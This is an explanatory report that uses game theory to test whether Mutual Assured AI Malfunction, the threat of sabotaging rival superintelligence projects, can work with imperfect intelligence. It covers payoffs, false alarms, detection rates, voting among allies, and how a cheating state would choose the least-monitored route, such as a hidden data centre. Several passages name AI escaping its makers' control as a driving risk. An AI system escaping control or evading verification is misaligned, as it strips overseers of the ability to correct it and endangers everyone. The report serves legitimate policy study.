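# Can threats of sabotage keep rival AI projects in check when monitoring is unreliable? The game theory

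## The problem: deterring a project you cannot see clearly

Sabotage deterrence means trying to discourage a rival's AI project by threatening to disable it through hacking, covert action or physical attack. The targets are projects to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every kind of thinking. Some strategists expect the first state with such a system to gain a military lead that no other state could undo. They reason that rivals would sabotage the project rather than let it finish, and that a state that knows this may decide the project is not worth starting.

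*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the best-known version of the idea that states can deter rival AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. The proposal depends heavily on spying, because a state can only threaten a project that it has some chance of finding. Evidence about secret research is patchy, so a state will sometimes mistake a harmless data centre for a dangerous one and sometimes miss a dangerous one. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to examine whether threats can restrain rivals under those conditions.

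### What MAIM threatens

MAIM's proposers single out one kind of AI development as a provocation, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves rather than as tools that people use. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give two reasons to fear it. Research at machine speed could turn a lead of a few months into one that rivals never close. It could also escape its makers' control, endangering allies and enemies alike. The risk of losing control gives a state grounds to interfere even when it trusts the other side's intentions.

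*Refining MAIM* (2025) checks the proposal against a list of conditions for deterrence and describes how the threatened response would escalate. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. The response starts with covert sabotage, such as interfering with a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Open cyberattacks come next, then physical strikes on AI infrastructure, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the target a chance to back down. It also suits an attacker who can only find out whether the milder measures work by trying them. The scheme's safety depends heavily on these milder measures. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, the threat would rest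 on missiles alone, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage could deter a rival because AI projects are so exposed today. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that a state cannot easily bury them. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A state could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from the race. A government considering a dash for superintelligence should therefore expect to pay for the project and then lose it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* draws the hopeful conclusion that the threat alone could be enough, without an attack.

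Strategists call this deterrence by denial, in which the would-be racer holds back because it expects to fail. In deterrence by punishment, it holds back because it expects to end up worse off even if it succeeds. MAIM relies mostly on denial, with punishment as the last step of escalation, and MIRI doubts that denial is strong enough. Developers who notice tampering can restore an earlier saved version of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably reached only 11% of the machines it could have hit. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued more slowly. Such role-play is weak evidence about real governments, and MIRI acknowledges that the sample is limited.

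Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM need not stop every project to be useful, since a state that insists on racing must spend heavily on protection and reveals its intentions by doing so. That is a fair defence of MAIM as a way of slowing a race. Deterrence requires more, because the prospect of sabotage has to make racing worth less to a state than holding back, and delay alone may or may not do that.

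### How this differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a missile launch is easier to deter because it crosses an obvious line, the victim can see it coming in time to react, and the victim knows who did it. A research programme, however, can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which stands out as the one that justifies an attack. It may also run in a concealed facility, and even when a project is in plain view, outsiders may be unsure how capable the resulting AI is.

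Hendrycks and Khoja think critics are holding MAIM to the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of preemption, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The distinction is sound, but it makes poor visibility a bigger problem. A state that plans to retaliate can wait until it has been attacked, but one that plans to preempt must act beforehand on whatever evidence it has, which may be wrong.

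Could a state wait anyway, and punish a rival after the fact? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a small formula that helps here. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage the attacker suffers if it does not, I the attacker's up-front cost, and V the prize for success. Attacking breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so the prize has to exceed

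V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With made-up values of I = 1 and D = 100, a first strike that works half the time is worthwhile if the prize exceeds 102. If it works one time in a hundred, the prize must exceed 10,000. Each side therefore has very little temptation to attack an enemy whose weapons would survive a first strike, and both can wait.

The same analysis finds no counterpart to this in a race to human-level AI and beyond. Once the leader has an AI that it controls, the follower has almost nothing left to strike back with, and if the leader loses control, both are ruined. On that view, sabotage has to come before the project finishes. This conclusion depends on the premise that winning is decisive, which Wildeford and Delaney question. Progress may come without a sudden jump, the follower may steal the leader's model, and well-protected nuclear forces may still deter whoever has the better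 AI.

Still, even in sympathetic accounts, the scheme depends on reliable monitoring. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, worry that a standoff based on mutual threats of sabotage stays stable only while states can see each other's projects clearly and have the means to damage them. They note that this makes security awkward, since it must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the technology, yet weak enough for a rival government to monitor and sabotage the project.

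### The terms of the game

A workable model has to leave out most of this detail. In the one used here, two states each choose whether to restrain or advance. A state that *restrains* holds back from superintelligence, for example by keeping its big data centres on ordinary commercial work. A state that *advances* pushes towards superintelligence in secret, for example by running fully automated AI research in an undeclared facility. Real governments have many options in between, and reducing them to two makes monitoring look easier than it is.

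An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no state can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. For example, driving on the right is an equilibrium because no driver does better by switching to the left when everyone else stays on the right. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone involved, and a situation can have more than one. A deterrent is stable, in the sense used here, if mutual restraint backed by the threat is an equilibrium.

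A *credible threat* is one that its maker would want to carry out when the moment came. MIRI splits credibility into capability, the technical means to do it, and will, the resolve to do it despite the harm to oneself. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth retells an example from the strategist Thomas Schelling in which the threat fails for lack of will. Two enemies stand in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Both could strike one, but neither can credibly threaten to, because the fire would kill them both.

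The watcher is the state that looks for a secret advance, and the watched state is the one it looks at. In a mutual standoff, each state is both. An *alarm* is a signal that the watched state is advancing. A *false alarm* occurs when the watched state is in fact showing restraint. For example, analysts might see a data centre drawing far more electricity than before and infer a secret training run, when the operator has only signed up more customers. A *missed detection* occurs when the watched state advances but the watcher gets no alarm, for example because the project is split among several ordinary-looking buildings.

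Who knows about the signal also matters. A *public signal* is one that both states see and that each knows the other has seen, such as an inspector's report read aloud to both delegations. A *private signal*, such as an intercepted message, reaches only one state. Most of what a spy agency learns is private, and the agency usually has good reasons to keep it that way.

The last term is the *discount factor*, written δ, which is the weight a state gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ = 0.95, a payoff of 100 next quarter counts as 95 today. Kluth notes that rivals who meet repeatedly can reach a stability that a single encounter does not allow. This is because each has future rounds to lose. A government that expects the contest to be over within the year has a much lower δ, so threats about later rounds will have little effect on it.

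### The running example

This report uses one set of payoffs throughout, taken from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of an agreement to pause frontier AI. A payoff is a score for how good an outcome is for a state. Gan builds the four scores from assumptions about survival, control and cost. They are illustrative, not estimates of what any government wants. Each cell gives the first state's payoff, then the second's.

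| | Second state restrains | Second state advances |
|---|---|---|
| **First state restrains** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **First state advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Each state's payoff is C = 2.5 if both show restraint, T = 3.2 if it alone advances, R = 1.0 if both race, and S = 0.6 if only its rival advances.

Now suppose that neither state can see what the other is doing, so neither can make its choice depend on the other's. If the rival restrains, a state gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by restraining, so advancing is better by 0.7. If the rival advances, the state gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by restraining, so advancing is better by 0.4. Each state therefore advances, whatever it believes about the other. Game theorists call advancing a dominant strategy and the overall pattern a prisoner's dilemma.

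Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing raises its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2 if the rival holds back, and from 0.6 to 1.0 if the rival races. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, and both states end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5 if both had held back. This can happen even if neither government is aggressive or confused. Trust alone would not prevent it, because a state sure of its rival's restraint would still gain by racing.

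Monitoring can make restraint the better choice by removing the 3.2 payoff. If each state saw every advance immediately, never raised a false alarm, and always answered an advance by racing, a state would get 1.0 from advancing and 2.5 from restraint. Real monitoring falls between this case and no detection at all.

Gan's model covers part of this problem. A watcher may fail to discover a rival's advance in time, but there are no false alarms, and both sides learn of every discovery. The watcher responds to a discovery by restarting its own AI programme, not by sabotaging its rival's. Testing MAIM requires a model in which alarms can be false, evidence can be private and the response is an attack.

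For that purpose, the example adds error rates that are assumed, not taken from Gan or from any measurement. Each period is one quarter of a year. The false-alarm rate, a = 5%, is the chance of an alarm in a quarter when the watched state is restraining. The detection rate, d = 50%, is the chance of an alarm in a quarter when it is advancing. The example also assumes a discount factor of δ = 0.95 per quarter and that Gan's four payoffs apply in every quarter, although Gan's game covers a single round of decisions.

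Even a 5% error rate adds up over time. In the example, a watcher facing a compliant rival has a 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, chance of at least one false alarm within a year. With two watchers whose errors are independent, the chance of at least one rises to 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Two states that both keep their word should therefore expect a spurious crisis roughly every two or three years. If they attack at every alarm, each of those crises would end in sabotage of an innocent project.

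Whether the threat can survive this depends on seven questions, best taken in order because the later answers draw on the earlier ones:

1. What are the payoffs, once sabotage is among the possible outcomes?
2. What can a watcher actually see, and how often will it be wrong?
3. When an alarm comes, is it credible that the watcher would respond?
4. Can punishment be harsh enough to deter an advance and still survive the false alarms?
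5. What if the signals are private, so that one state punishes for reasons the other cannot check?
6. What if a single missed advance is final, and leaves nobody able to punish it?
7. When an AI project breaks down, was it sabotage, and who carried it out?

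## Writing down the payoffs

How good monitoring has to be depends on what a state would do if nobody were watching. In the running example, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so monitoring is useless unless discovery leads to a penalty. Some published models of the AI race rank the outcomes differently, and in those a state that trusted its rival to hold back would do the same without being threatened. A modeller has to choose between these games before adding false alarms to the model.

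### RAND's race, played once

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American policy institute RAND, models the race as a game between two countries that each choose a pace. The *baseline* pace leaves time for reducing risks, and the *accelerated* pace gives up that time for speed. Exactly one country will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The winner gets A and the other country gets a smaller amount, B. If both move at the same pace, they have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower one wins with probability x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, war and loss of control over the AI.

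Suppose the rival stays at the baseline pace. A country that accelerates raises its own chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it also brings on the cost c. Accelerating therefore pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If the rival is already racing, both countries face c whether or not the second country joins in, so its best reply is always to race.

The table gives one country's payoffs for the made-up values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, which make the gain from accelerating equal to 2.

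| This country's pace | c = 1, rival at baseline | c = 1, rival accelerates | c = 3, rival at baseline | c = 3, rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| **Accelerated** | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

With c = 1, accelerating is better in both columns, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 3, each country does best by matching its rival, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and other writers call it a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

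Monitoring serves a different purpose in each case. When c = 1, a country gains by accelerating even if it knows for certain that its rival is holding back, so monitoring has to deter acceleration. If the rival discovers the acceleration and responds by accelerating too, the cheating country gets 5 instead of 7. This has to happen at least half the time for cheating to be worth no more than the 6 from restraint.

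When c = 3, monitoring only has to reassure each country that its rival is likely to be holding back. A country will hold back even without the threat of a penalty, as long as it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that its rival is doing the same. A run of false alarms could still push that estimate below two-thirds and start a race that neither country wanted.

### The case for a trust dilemma

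Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Advocates of racing need to assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions hold, racing is extremely dangerous for the state that races.

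The first danger Katzke and Futerman describe is war, because a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. They also think the state could lose control of the AI. A system able to defeat a superpower's military could threaten the state that made it, and the very rapid progress needed for a decisive advantage would also make control hardest. Finally, whoever controlled such a system would hold enormous power at home, which could end liberal democracy in the United States. They conclude that states prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to, so a system for verifying restraint could be enough to prevent a race.

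This is a strong argument against treating winning as safe, but a weaker proof that the game is a trust dilemma. That depends on the dangers outweighing the prize, and the paper takes no position on how likely loss of control is. In RAND's notation, it gives good reasons to think c is large but doesn't show that c is larger than (0.5 − x)(A − B). The same weakness applies to the thesis of Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In a single round with no penalties, that holds only if racing alone has a lower payoff than restraining together.

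A government may also face both kinds of temptation at once. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, a 2026 report by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, models states that can comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Fear of catastrophe partly deters a state that expects to share in the harm it might cause. When a state cheats purely to reach AGI first, stopping it requires detection.

### The race, repeated until somebody wins

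Real governments can revise their plans, so Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose again each round. They note that the usual results about repeated games do not fit a race to AGI. If two players know that a prisoner's dilemma will last exactly ten rounds, they have no reason to cooperate in the tenth, so they have none in the ninth, and so on back to the first. If the game goes on forever, or for an unknown time, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating. A race to AGI might end in any round, and most of the payoff comes when it ends.

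Write λ for the chance that AGI arrives in a given round and G for the gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B). In rounds without AGI, each country earns an interim return from ordinary progress: u if both keep to the baseline, v if both accelerate, and w for a country that accelerates alone. Now suppose both start at the baseline and switch to accelerating forever once either one cheats. Restraint holds if

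c + ((1 − λ)/λ)(u − v) > λG + (1 − λ)(w − v).

The left side is what a cheat loses by turning lasting restraint into a lasting race, and the right side is what it gains in the one round before its rival reacts. With the numbers above, c = 1 and interim returns of zero, the condition becomes 1 > 2λ. Restraint can therefore survive even in the prisoner's dilemma if AGI has less than a 50% chance of arriving in any one round. If a round lasts a year, this condition is easy to meet when AGI is probably decades away, but the threat fails when AGI is more likely than not to arrive this year.

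The result has two weaknesses here. It assumes that each country sees what the other did in the last round, but a state watching a secret project cannot rely on seeing this. It also holds λ fixed, so accelerating changes who is likely to win but not how soon the race ends. If a state could end the race sooner by cheating, its rival would have fewer rounds in which to respond.

### Where the running example's numbers come from

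Gan builds the four payoffs of the running example from more basic quantities. Let Y be the value a state puts on surviving, apart from any strategic power, and Z the extra value of having full strategic control. Two states that make the same choice split control equally. Developing AI actively costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A catastrophe wipes out Y and Z, and its probability is p₀, p₁ or p₂ when zero, one or two states advance. The payoffs are then

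C = (1 − p₀)(Y + Z/2) − 0.2

T = (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − 0.8

R = (1 − p₂)(Y + Z/2) − 0.8

S = (1 − p₁)Y − 0.2.

Gan sets Y = 1, Z = 4, p₀ = 10%, p₁ = 20% and p₂ = 40%. The payoffs are then C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 for mutual restraint and R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 for a mutual race. The difference is 1.5, of which 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower spending on development.

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the choice of Y and Z. This matters because modest changes to the inputs produce a different game. The first row of the table is Gan's. The other rows are new calculations that use Gan's formulas and change one input each.

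| Inputs | C | T | R | S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's values | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| One racer is as dangerous as two (p₁ = 40%) | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Trust dilemma |
| A mutual race is much more dangerous (p₂ = 75%) | 2.5 | 3.2 | −0.05 | 0.6 | Chicken |
| Control is worth no more than survival (Z = 1) | 1.15 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Restraint is always best |

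The second row is roughly the world Katzke and Futerman describe. The switch happens once a lone racer's risk of catastrophe passes 34%, and reasonable people disagree about whether the true risk is above that.

The third row is Chicken, the game of two drivers heading straight at each other, which Kluth thinks fits the AI race better than the prisoner's dilemma. Each state would like to race alone, but if its rival is certain to race, it does better to give way. Gan's separate simulation of AI development also uses the 75% figure, as the chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down. Gan takes it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the top of a range. With Gan's lower figure of 25%, the game stays a prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, a threat to answer racing with racing is hard to believe. The same problem arises when the watcher has to decide how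 to respond to an alarm.

The prisoner's dilemma remains a sensible choice for testing MAIM because it gives each state a reason to race even if it is sure its rival will hold back, so threats can make a difference. If a state would hold back once it was sure its rival would too, inspections could be enough, without anyone planning sabotage.

### Adding sabotage

In the models described so far, the only response to a rival's advance has been to race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also published by RAND, includes sabotage from the start. The first version of its model is a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is for each to sabotage the other.

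Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilising arms that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, followed by repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each makes the rivalry more intense and less stable. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of the technology, and AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Repetition helps restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model but hurts it in Root's, so its effect depends on what happens in the later rounds.

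Root's first game also raises a difficulty for MAIM. If sabotage is a dominant strategy, a state will sabotage its rival whether or not the rival is racing. The prospect of sabotage then gives the rival no reason to hold back, because holding back would not prevent it. Deterrence requires sabotage to be likely if a state races and unlikely if it holds back.

To add that kind of sabotage to the running example, let q be the chance that an attack works, k the saboteur's loss from carrying it out, and b the damage the target does in return. Let h be any harm to the target beyond losing the project, such as wrecked data centres that also served ordinary customers. Suppose a successful attack returns both states to mutual restraint. If the target was advancing, development has already reduced its payoff by 0.8, whereas pausing would have reduced it by 0.2, so it ends up with 1.9 − h rather than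 2.5. These entries are assumptions added to Gan's payoffs.

| | Saboteur's payoff | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Target was advancing, attack works** | 2.5 − k − b | 1.9 − h |
| **Target was advancing, attack fails** | 0.6 − k − b | 3.2 |
| **Target was restraining, attack works** | 2.5 − k − b | 2.5 − h |

Begin with perfect monitoring, so that every advance meets an attack. Advancing is then worth q(1.9 − h) + (1 − q) × 3.2, and it is no better than restraint if

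q ≥ 0.7 / (1.3 + h).

Sabotage has to work at least 54% of the time when h = 0, which is pure denial, but only 30% of the time when h = 1. Extra harm can therefore make up for unreliable sabotage, but a state that was keeping its word suffers the same harm when the watcher attacks by mistake, as the last row of the table shows.

Imperfect detection makes the requirement harder to meet. In the running example, an advance sets off an alarm in only half of all quarters. If a single quarter decided the contest and h were zero, denial alone would not quite deter an advance, because advancing would be worth 2.55 and restraint 2.5 even if the saboteur attacked after every alarm and never failed.

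### What MAIM leaves blank

Filling in this table for the real world requires values that the MAIM proposal mostly does not give. MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, each of which relates to some part of the game.

Three conditions concern the red line, the act that is supposed to trigger a response. A state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, others must be able to monitor whether it does, and everyone must know where the line is. In the model, the line separates "restrain" from "advance". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) do not define it precisely, although Hendrycks has since offered the intelligence recursion as an example. MIRI points out that AI systems improve across many skills at once, so a system trained to program better may also become better at AI research. Its abilities can also grow after training, when developers give it better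 tools. A state might therefore cross the line without deciding to advance, and the model would be wrong to assume that states simply choose between the two actions.

The next two conditions, capability and will, together make a threat credible. Capability corresponds to q, and estimates of it differ widely. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on sabotage being relatively easy, while *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND analyst, argues that neither country could carry out the threat without using nuclear weapons. If sabotage only delays projects, as MIRI expects, the first row of the table changes. A delayed project still yields 3.2 minus the target's loss from the delay, so that loss must exceed 0.7 to deter the target, however reliably the attack works. Will depends on k and b, for which MAIM gives no figures either.

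The threatened loss must also be bigger than the expected gain. The MAIM paper describes the gain as anything up to permanent domination of all rivals, which is hard to quantify. If T were 10 instead of 3.2, pure denial would have to succeed about 93% of the time, even with perfect monitoring. Restraint may also be worth less than the example assumes. MIRI doubts that either China or the United States is satisfied enough with its present position to accept the risk of falling behind, and such dissatisfaction would lower C.

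The seventh condition is that the target must respond to incentives at all. MIRI thinks a cautious leadership might give up a gamble that looked good on average because failure was so likely, while a frightened one might take a gamble that looked bad. The formulas above assume that a state cares only about averages. MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chip-making or large concentrations of computing power, where violations would be easier to see and block. This would mean losing some of the benefits of advanced AI.

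### Mistakes that change the answer

A model of a race with a final winner should discount future payoffs for the chance that the race ends first. If that chance is 10% each quarter, then with the example's discount factor of 0.95, a payoff one year away should count for about 53% of its face value, rather than the 81% it would count for if the race went on forever. Threats about the future lose force accordingly. The model should also count the prize only once, because Gan's T includes the value of gaining strategic control, which a state can win only one time. Using 3.2 as a quarterly payoff is convenient for studying temptation in a single quarter, but a model that lets a state collect it every quarter greatly overstates the value of racing.

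Another mistake is to count the threat of attack twice. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is unattractive partly because rivals might attack the racer, and a modeller might lower T for that reason and then add sabotage as a separate penalty. Lowering T in this way also hides the role of monitoring, since rivals can attack a project only if they find it.

The choice being modeled must also be clear. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* distinguishes building nuclear weapons, which can be a prisoner's dilemma, from using them, which becomes a stag hunt if both arsenals would survive a first strike. MAIM concerns the choice to build, while the stability of the Cold War standoff is evidence about the choice to use weapons.

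Finally, the two states may have different payoffs and different beliefs about risk, though Abraham and colleagues and the running example both treat them as identical. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, in which one state is ahead. In one of the model's four possible outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. According to the newspaper's account, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see catastrophe as worse, but cutting its supply of chips does not have the same effect.

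## Estimating false alarms and missed detections

How reliably a threat of sabotage targets racing states and spares restrained ones depends on the watcher's error rates. The running example sets these at a = 5% and d = 50% per quarter. These two numbers summarize a lot of messy intelligence work, and the watcher can adjust them to some extent.

### Turning evidence into two numbers

Analysts tracking a rival's AI work might look at electricity use, chip purchases, satellite photographs, intercepted messages and which researchers have stopped publishing. Suppose they combine all this into one suspicion score each quarter. Some innocent states will score higher than some guilty ones. The watcher picks a threshold and treats any score above it as an alarm, so the threshold determines both a and d.

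With a lower threshold, the watcher catches more advances but also accuses more innocent projects. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots d against a for every possible threshold. If the evidence is worthless, the curve is a straight diagonal, because an alarm is equally likely whether or not there has been an advance. Better evidence bends the curve towards the corner where the watcher catches every advance and never raises a false alarm.

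The table gives six points on one such curve for the running example, calculated by assuming that scores follow a bell curve of the same width whether the state restrains or advances. The two averages are set 1.645 standard deviations apart so that one row matches the example's 5% false-alarm rate and 50% missed-detection rate. Thresholds are in standard deviations above a restraining state's average score.

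| Threshold | False-alarm rate (a) | Detection rate (d) | d − a (percentage points) | d/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40% | 92% | 52 | 2.3 |
| 0.84 | 20% | 79% | 59 | 3.9 |
| 1.28 | 10% | 64% | 54 | 6.4 |
| **1.645 (running example)** | 5% | 50% | 45 | 10 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 25% | 24 | 25 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 7% | 7 | 74 |

If every alarm brings a fixed penalty, a restraining state incurs it with probability a and an advancing state with probability d. The difference d − a matters for deterrence because advancing raises a state's expected penalty by (d − a) times the fixed penalty. The likelihood ratio d/a matters for belief because an alarm multiplies the watcher's earlier odds of an advance by that ratio. Later steps use the ratio to decide whether to act on an alarm and the difference to set a punishment that deters.

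Unfortunately, no single threshold maximizes both the difference and the ratio. In the table, the difference peaks at a false-alarm rate of about 20%, while the ratio keeps rising with the threshold. A watcher that wants the largest difference will end up near the second row and falsely accuse a compliant rival in about one quarter out of five. If it insists on near-certainty instead, it will end up near the bottom row, where a rival can advance for a quarter with a 93% chance of setting off no alarm.

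### Combining sources

Adding a second source of evidence can catch more advances at the same false-alarm rate, whereas moving the threshold only exchanges one error for the other. Suppose satellites and human informants each have the example's error rates and make their mistakes independently. If the watcher acts only when both raise an alarm, a falls to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% and d to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. If it acts when either does, a rises to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% and d to 1 − 0.5² = 75%. On the curve above, a single source would catch only about 12% of advances at a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, and about 64% at 9.75%.

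These gains shrink when the sources make the same mistakes. Two agencies may read the same forged memo, or a rival may fool both with the same decoy building. If the correlation between the two alarms is ρ, the chance that both go off by mistake is a² + ρa(1 − a). The same formula with d in place of a gives the chance that both catch a real advance. The table compares independent alarms with alarms whose correlation is assumed to be 0.5.

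| Rule | Independent: a, d | Correlation 0.5: a, d |
|---|---|---|
| **One source only** | 5%, 50% | 5%, 50% |
| **Both must raise an alarm** | 0.25%, 25% | 2.6%, 37.5% |
| **Either is enough** | 9.75%, 75% | 7.4%, 62.5% |

When the watcher requires both alarms, correlation cuts the likelihood ratio from 100 to about 14. A watcher who assumed the alarms were independent would be far too confident when both went off.

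The sources need not be equally good. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes an efficient way to look for secret nuclear sites, which is to screen widely with cheap methods that raise many false alarms and then check the suspects with costly, reliable ones. Suppose a cheap screen for AI projects has the 20% false-alarm rate and 79% detection rate in the table's second row, and a close inspection then wrongly confirms 5% of innocent suspects and rightly confirms 90% of guilty ones. If the errors are independent, the two steps together have a 1% false-alarm rate and a 71% detection rate. With a higher threshold, the screen alone could also reach a 1% false-alarm rate, but it would detect only 25% of guilty projects. The close inspection needs access, however, which a rival may refuse.

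### Votes among allies

The same arithmetic applies when several governments decide together. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, models an alliance that jointly controls a deterrent and votes on whether to use it. Each member votes to retaliate with probability p after a real attack and q after a false one. These correspond to d and a, except that p also reflects how willing the member is to retaliate. If all n members have the same p, vote independently and need at least k votes, the alliance retaliates after a real attack with probability

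R = Σ (n choose j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n.

Putting q in place of p gives F, the probability of retaliating by mistake. For four watchers with the running example's error rates, the formula gives:

| Votes needed | Mistaken response (F) | Response to a real advance (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 18.5% | 94% |
| 2 of 4 | 1.4% | 69% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.05% | 31% |
| 4 of 4 | 0.0006% | 6% |

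Requiring two votes out of four produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed detections than relying on a single watcher. Aambø finds something similar after testing seven ways of weighting four members' votes against 14 invented sets of error rates. Each weighting was scored by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect judgement. Equal votes averaged 0.932, while leaving the decision to one member averaged 0.719. With equal votes, the threshold that maximized R − F was usually two. Excluding one set of error rates that was close to guesswork, members following this rule retaliated after 92% of real attacks and 12% of false ones.

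Maximising R − F gives equal weight to missed attacks and mistaken retaliation, and doesn't account for how rare attacks are. With a 12% chance of mistaken retaliation each quarter, the alliance would attack an innocent state about once every two years. Aambø also calculates that a 92% chance of retaliation deters an attacker unless the gain from attacking is more than about 11.5 times the loss from retaliation. This assumes that an adversary that holds back is safe. If it still faced the 12% chance of mistaken retaliation, the limit would fall to about 10 times. The model also generously assumes that allies vote independently, which Aambø calls highly unlikely in practice because they share intelligence and influence one another.

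A vote can reduce mistakes only if it binds the members. Under MAIM, any state with the means can sabotage a project based only on its own alarm. If four rivals each do so, the effect is the same as the one-vote rule, and a compliant state would face at least one mistaken attack in 18.5% of quarters.

### The evader's choice

So far d has been a fixed number, but a state that plans to cheat will look for the method the watcher is least likely to notice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verification of large-scale AI work into four tasks. The watcher must check that a state used its declared chips as it says, that those uses follow the rules, that the declared data centres do no secret work, and that there are no hidden data centres. To cheat, a state only has to get past one of these checks. If the watcher would catch cheating 90% of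 the time on the first three and 50% of the time on hidden data centres, a sensible state would cheat by building a hidden data centre, so d is about 50%. The average of the four figures, 80%, would be much too high. Using the lowest figure is still approximate, because a state could also combine several small violations.

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification to cover these tasks:

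- security features built into the chips
- devices that tap the data passing between chips
- sensors that record things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Each layer, if fully built, would cover all four tasks, so adding one helps the watcher detect every kind of cheating. Suppose any one layer can trigger the alarm and the layers' errors are independent. Three layers that each caught half of all hidden data centres would then together catch 87.5%, but the false alarm rate would rise from 5% for one layer to about 14% for all three.

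Many of the technical layers still need to be invented or tested, and most of the six depend on cooperation from the watched state. Without a treaty, MAIM would rely mainly on national intelligence, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective that would be. The layers that rely on people work because large projects are hard to keep secret. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could shrink these numbers. This is a particular problem for MAIM because its proposers most want to deter fully automated research, which would need the fewest people who might talk.

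### Arnold's critique and the reply

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states will struggle to observe one another's progress well enough for MAIM to work. American analysts might raise a false alarm, he writes, if they see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. They might also miss a powerful new model design and fail to respond to a project that is close to superintelligence.

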